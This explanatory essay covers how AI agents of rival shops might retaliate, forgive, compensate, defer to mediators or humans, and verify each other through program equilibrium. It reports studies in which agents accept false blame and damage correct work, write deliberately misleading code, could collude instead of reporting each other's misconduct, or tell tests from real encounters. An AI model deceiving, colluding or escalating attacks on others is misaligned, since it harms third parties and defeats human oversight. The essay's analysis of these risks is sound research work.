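The method covers only agents that use a vendor's model, and it depends on the vendor being honest. Someone who discovered a marking could frame a rival by passing the same text to the rival's agent within the search period. To protect privacy, the vendor runs the search itself and shows the investigator nothing from unrelated sessions. Only authorised bodies may request a search, and the vendor records each request. But the vendor must store everyone's sessions for some time, and a government could try to use the same search to unmask a critic.

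These tools could lead an investigator to Cedar's account, but they wouldn't show what Cedar wanted unless a trustworthy log included Cedar's instructions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests relying less on such evidence by agreeing in advance who is responsible for each part of a system. Birch could then approach someone about the damage before anyone had established which copy caused it or why.

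## How should AI agents respond when the blame may be mistaken?

An AI agent that may be blaming the wrong party should do less harm in return than it suffered, and should delay anything irreversible until somebody has checked the evidence. But a real attacker can exploit any of these rules, and rules that each deter attacks on their own can fail to deter them when combined.

### What speed does to a mistake

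Suppose an agent wrongly blames its rival in one of every 10,000 interactions. If Alder and Birch interact once a week, this happens on average about once every 192 years. If their agents interact 1,000 times an hour, it happens on average every ten hours.

The damage then depends on how strongly each side retaliates. If the first harm counts as 1, this is the size of the latest retaliation:

| Retaliations so far | Each one fifth stronger than the harm received | Each one fifth weaker |
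|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 38 | 0.01 |

At 1,000 interactions an hour, ten retaliations take 36 seconds, so the operators would probably learn of the fight only afterwards. SIPRI cites the 2010 "flash crash", in which high-frequency trading programs reacting to each other contributed to a 15-minute fall in the US stock market that cost about a trillion dollars. Those programs were trading rather than retaliating, but the crash shows how far automated reactions can escalate in minutes.

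### Forgiving some attacks, or hitting back less

Generous tit for tat still works well when agents act quickly. If they forgive one attack in three, the highest safe rate, a mistake causes two retaliations on average, and at this speed those are over in about seven seconds.

However, a fixed forgiveness rate does not depend on the evidence or the stakes. Birch would forgive a third of attacks even when it could prove them, and would retaliate for two thirds of outages even when it could barely explain them. Forgiving even one attack may be too much if that attack deletes all of Birch's customer records.

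Birch could instead cap its retaliation below the harm it received. If both sides retaliate with 80% of the harm they last received, the retaliations add up to four times the original harm (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 and so on). At 50%, they add up to only the original harm. But each side measures its own losses, and if both overestimate them by 30%, the 80% cap makes each retaliation 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 times the last. The exchange then grows even though both sides believe they are being lenient.

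A cap also weakens deterrence. An 80% cap reduces Alder's loss from retaliation from 3 to 2.4, which still outweighs the gain of 2 from an attack if another meeting is almost certain. But if Birch also forgives one attack in three, Alder's expected loss falls to 1.6, which is less than the gain. Under this cap, Birch can forgive at most one attack in six without making attacks worthwhile.

### Asking the suspect

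Birch could ask Alder for an explanation before retaliating. A real attacker would use the delay, since a ten-minute pause at 1,000 interactions an hour allows about 167 more attacks. Birch can limit this by blocking Alder's access while it waits, and can easily restore access if Alder turns out to be innocent.

The larger problem is that an accused agent's answer may be worthless, since a guilty agent can lie and an innocent one may confess. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes agents that accept false accusations and then damage correct work. In its test, the agent can't access the evidence that would clear it. It should leave its work alone and ask for that evidence. If it changes the work instead, the test runs a fixed series of later events to see what breaks.

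An apology is also poor evidence of guilt. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano et al., 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even after both sides had cooperated. Mistral Large 3 apologised after the other side had exploited it, then kept defecting even when its opponent cooperated. Silence isn't a sign of intent either, because the models in Payne's nuclear game never admitted their accidents.

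Birch should ask for evidence it can check, such as Alder's logs or its agent's instructions, and give little weight to an unsupported confession or denial.

### Stronger evidence for harsher retaliation

Birch could also scale its retaliation to the strength of the evidence. Suppose it limits the expected harm to an innocent suspect to 0.3 per incident. If it is 90% sure of Alder's guilt, it can inflict the full 3, because a 10% chance of wrongly inflicting 3 is an expected harm of 0.3. At 70% it can inflict only 1, and at 50% only 0.6.

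This protects innocent rivals from the worst mistakes, but it rewards attackers that conceal their involvement. Retaliation must inflict a loss of at least 2 to cancel the gain from an attack, and Birch can inflict that much only if it is at least 85% sure who attacked. An attacker that keeps Birch's confidence below 85% therefore always gains more than it loses.

The rule also depends on an honest estimate of guilt, which a party to the dispute may be unable to make. People tend to blame circumstances for their own failures but not for other people's, a bias psychologists call actor-observer asymmetry. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) tests language models for this bias using 200 records of failures, half of them between agents, that are deliberately ambiguous about who was at fault. The models' verdicts changed with the perspective they were given.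 DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 31% on the measure of this bias in the cases between agents.

### Paying for a mistake

An agent that has caused harm by accident, or retaliated against the wrong party, can compensate the victim. Compensation is harder to fake than an apology because the agent has to give up something of value.

Ufeoshi and colleagues tested compensation between two copies of the same model. They gave both copies the result of a previous round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, scored in penalties. In one version, a lone defector had a penalty of 0 and its victim had 10. An agent that apologised could take over part of the other's penalty, so if the defector took over 5, each would have 5. Each agent then saw what the other had offered and chose its next move.

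After one side had defected alone, apologies with compensation led to mutual cooperation between GPT-5.5 agents and between Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, but not between Claude agents or between Mistral agents. Compensation therefore doesn't guarantee cooperation, even between identical models. The experiment doesn't show whether compensation can repair a long relationship, because it stopped after one move following the apology, and the agents had not actually played the round they were apologising for.

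Compensation also has to be large enough to deter attacks. If Alder gains 2 from an attack and pays only when Birch can prove it, say half the time, the payment must be at least 4, or Alder still profits on average. But a payment larger than Birch's loss of 3 gives Birch a reason to claim attacks that never happened.

### Letting somebody else decide

A neutral party has no losses of its own to exaggerate. Humans are the obvious choice for this role, but they are slow. Suppose an agent has 100 rivals, interacts with each 1,000 times an hour, and makes a mistaken accusation once in every 10,000 interactions. It would make ten mistaken accusations an hour. If each took 15 minutes to check, checking them would keep two and a half people busy full time, not counting the time needed to look at real attacks.

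As a practical compromise, agents can call a human only when the harm or the number of retaliations passes a limit. SIPRI reports that AI companies already use such "circuit breakers" to monitor their own agents. If both sides had to stop after three retaliations, the growing exchange in the table would reach only 1.7 times the original harm. But if only Birch had to stop, Alder could provoke it three times and then attack without retaliation.

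*ClashBench* (2026), which tests agents in conflicts over resources, sets a sensible standard for when an agent should stop. An agent passes only if it recognises the conflict, reports it to its user, and either asks for a decision or stops and leaves the matter to the user. It fails if it interferes with the other party before the user has decided.

Agents can also delegate their choice to a mediator whose rules everyone knows in advance, as in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Suppose the mediator holds back for both shops if both delegate, and attacks on behalf of a shop that delegates alone. If both delegate, each gets 3. If Alder withdraws, the mediator attacks for Birch and Alder gets at most 1, so Alder has no reason to withdraw. The mediator's rules don't depend on what happened last weekend, so a false belief about it can't start a fight.

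Tewolde and colleagues compared this with other ways of supporting cooperation, using six models in four games. They told each model to maximise its own points. In the results below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates:

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| A single game with no support | 0.07 |
| New partners, with their past moves shown | 0.32 |
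| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Binding contract with payments | 0.80 |

The agents saw one another's past moves correctly. Mistaken blame would probably lower the scores for repeated play and past records, and leave the mediator's score about the same. But enemies may find it hard to agree on a mediator, since both have to let it control their agents.

### Agents that can read each other's code

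Program equilibrium removes the need for a mediator. Each player submits a program that reads the other's program before choosing a move. A pair of programs is in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004 and showed that such programs can cooperate even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once.

His program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both shops submit it, both hold back, and a shop that changed its program to attack would be attacked in return. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, credits earlier versions to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. But the copies must match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one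 copy, which doesn't change how it runs, would make the programs defect against each other.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used proof instead of matching. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as FairBot's logic proves only true statements, no program can exploit it.

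Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious because each waits for a proof about the other. Suppose a system can prove that if a statement has a proof, then the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, the system can then prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If it had a proof, both would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. This meets the theorem's condition, so the proof exists and both cooperate.

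A real program must stop searching for a proof at some point. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that two such programs still cooperate if the limit on proof length is high enough.

### A worked example

Oesterheld's program, from *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), needs no proofs. It cooperates unconditionally with a small probability *ε*, and otherwise runs the other side's program and copies the move that program makes. Suppose Alder and Birch both submit it for a single weekend, with *ε* set to 1/10.

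Birch's program usually has to run Alder's, which usually has to run Birch's again, and so on. Each step has a one-in-ten chance of ending the chain, so the chain lasts ten steps on average. The last program in the chain holds back, and every program before it copies that move. So both shops always hold back and get 3 each.

Now suppose Alder submits a program that always attacks. Birch's program holds back one time in ten and otherwise copies the attack, so Alder averages

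0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4.

Alder could attack only rarely. Each attack gains it 2 but makes Birch's program attack almost as often, for an expected loss of 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. As with forgiveness in generous tit for tat, Alder gains nothing overall by attacking as long as *ε* is at most 1/3. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat because both start by cooperating and then copy the other side.

In his 2022 note, Oesterheld shows that this program also cooperates with FairBot. Operators could therefore choose different methods and their agents would still cooperate, which would not happen with programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves.

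### Why reading code doesn't settle blame

Suppose fake orders flooded Birch's site last weekend. Alder's program can show Birch that Alder will hold back this weekend, but it can't show who sent the orders. Alder may have replaced an earlier program that attacked, or Cedar may be responsible.

If the shops only want peace from now on, they may not need to know who attacked in the past. The programs described above don't use any record of past attacks, so a false accusation can't make them fight, but they also don't punish those attacks. If the shops add a rule that does, their programs must rely on some record of who attacked, and a false entry will trigger retaliation. Both sides could predict that retaliation by reading the code, but the code wouldn't show them that the entry was false.

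Oesterheld's program is also hard to extend to a third party such as Cedar, because each program would have to run two others. With *ε* at 1/10, each run would start 1.8 more runs on average, so the calculation could grow without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) gives this as one reason the program works poorly with more than two players.

Today's agents are also much harder to read than these short programs, because their behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical parameters. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that no general method can verify what an arbitrary program will do. They propose that agents write their strategies as ordinary code and use language models to read each other's code.

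Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was correct about 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. These models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. But an error rate of 12% would be a new source of mistaken blame, because an agent that misreads a peaceful program may attack it.

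In the same study, agents built on the Kimi-K2 model wrote programs, then read their opponent's previous program and rewrote their own ten times. The researchers told some agents to deceive where it helped and others to avoid exploiting anyone. Only the deceptive agents often wrote misleading code, but they did not do much better than their opponents. During play, agents relied on reading code mostly in the first round and later responded more to what had happened.

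Agents can cooperate with only partial access to each other, if it reveals the right things. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of programs and found that programs generally cooperated more when they had more information about each other. But they also proved that if each side can switch to an attacking program without the other noticing, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which here is mutual attack. Testing an agent from outside has this weakness if the agent can tell a test from a real encounter.

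Duclaux and colleagues worry mainly about too much cooperation. If one AI agent is supposed to report another's misconduct, mutual restraint between them is collusion, and giving them less information about each other may be safer.

### Threats that can't be taken back

Once both sides have submitted a program they can no longer change, they have made a binding commitment. Retaliation often hurts the side that carries it out, and binding commitments solve this problem.

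Suppose Birch threatens ten weekends of attacks if Alder attacks once, and Alder would fight back. Each shop loses 2 per weekend of mutual attack, so the full punishment would take 20 from each, far more than the 2 Alder gains from its first attack. But once Alder has attacked, Birch would avoid losing 20 by not retaliating, and Alder may count on that. If Birch's agent must carry out the threat whatever Birch later wants, Alder has to take it seriously.

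Suppose Cedar made the first attack, and Birch discovers this after one weekend of fighting. If Birch's order is binding, the fighting continues for nine more weekends and each shop loses another 18. If Birch could cancel the order, the shops would avoid this loss, but Alder might not believe the order in the first place.

Birch can escape part of this dilemma by giving the power to cancel the order to someone who gains nothing from using it. For example, the order could end if the hosting company finds that the traffic came from another customer. Then Alder can't rely on Birch's reluctance to fight, and an innocent Alder has a way to stop the punishment. This works only if the hosting company is honest and reaches its finding before most of the damage is done.

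Agents can already negotiate binding agreements. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents cross a board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square. Each agent held mostly one colour, so many needed the other's help. An agent could accept help and later break an ordinary promise to return it, but under a contract, software transferred the promised chips automatically. The contracts could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading.

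Automatic enforcement can punish mistakes. For example, if an agent had promised a chip but no longer had it when the other agent needed it, its score immediately became zero, whether it had miscounted or deliberately spent the chip elsewhere.

Automatic enforcement is safer for promises to help than for threats to harm, because a mistaken transfer of chips is easy to reverse, while a mistaken attack may destroy something. An agent could reasonably bind itself to pay compensation or to stop when a neutral party asks, but let a human decide whether to use its harshest retaliation.

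### How can a strong party show that it will hold back?

If Alder becomes so strong that Birch can't hurt it, reciprocity will no longer restrain Alder. Birch may foresee this and attack while it still can. To prevent this, Alder would have to convince Birch that it would show restraint even without the threat of retaliation. Two papers from 2026 consider how strong parties could do this, but they concern governments, not AI agents.

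*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure its rivals if they feared that powerful AI would let it threaten their survival. That fear might lead them to risk a preventive war, even if it was unfounded.

The United States could make public promises, so that breaking them would damage its reputation. But an aggressive government would make the same promises and wait. A promise distinguishes a sincere government from an aggressive one only if the aggressive government would lose more than it gained by breaking it, and the gain from overwhelming power might be enormous. Penalties that look large today might also look trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. Even a sincere government can be replaced by one with other aims.

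Patell and Guest therefore also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which make the feared action very difficult or impossible. Their other proposals include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that govern how AI models behave, and using hardware to prevent models from having certain capabilities. They accept that rivals would be hard to reassure if they were certain the United States alone would gain such power. But in practice rivals would be unsure about its capabilities and intentions, so more modest measures might be enough to prevent a war.

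A guarantee reassures others only if they can check it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares military AI with nuclear missiles. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted. AI systems have no comparable physical sign of what they will do, and methods for examining a model's inner workings do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

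Until such methods exist, Fujimoto and Benz see more promise in confidence-building measures, through which governments share information about their military AI without agreeing to limits. The closest equivalent to a foreclosure guarantee for AI agents would be for Alder to withhold the permissions its agent needs to attack, and let an outsider check which permissions the agent has. Checking permissions is much easier than checking intentions, though Birch would still have to trust that Alder wasn't running a second agent.
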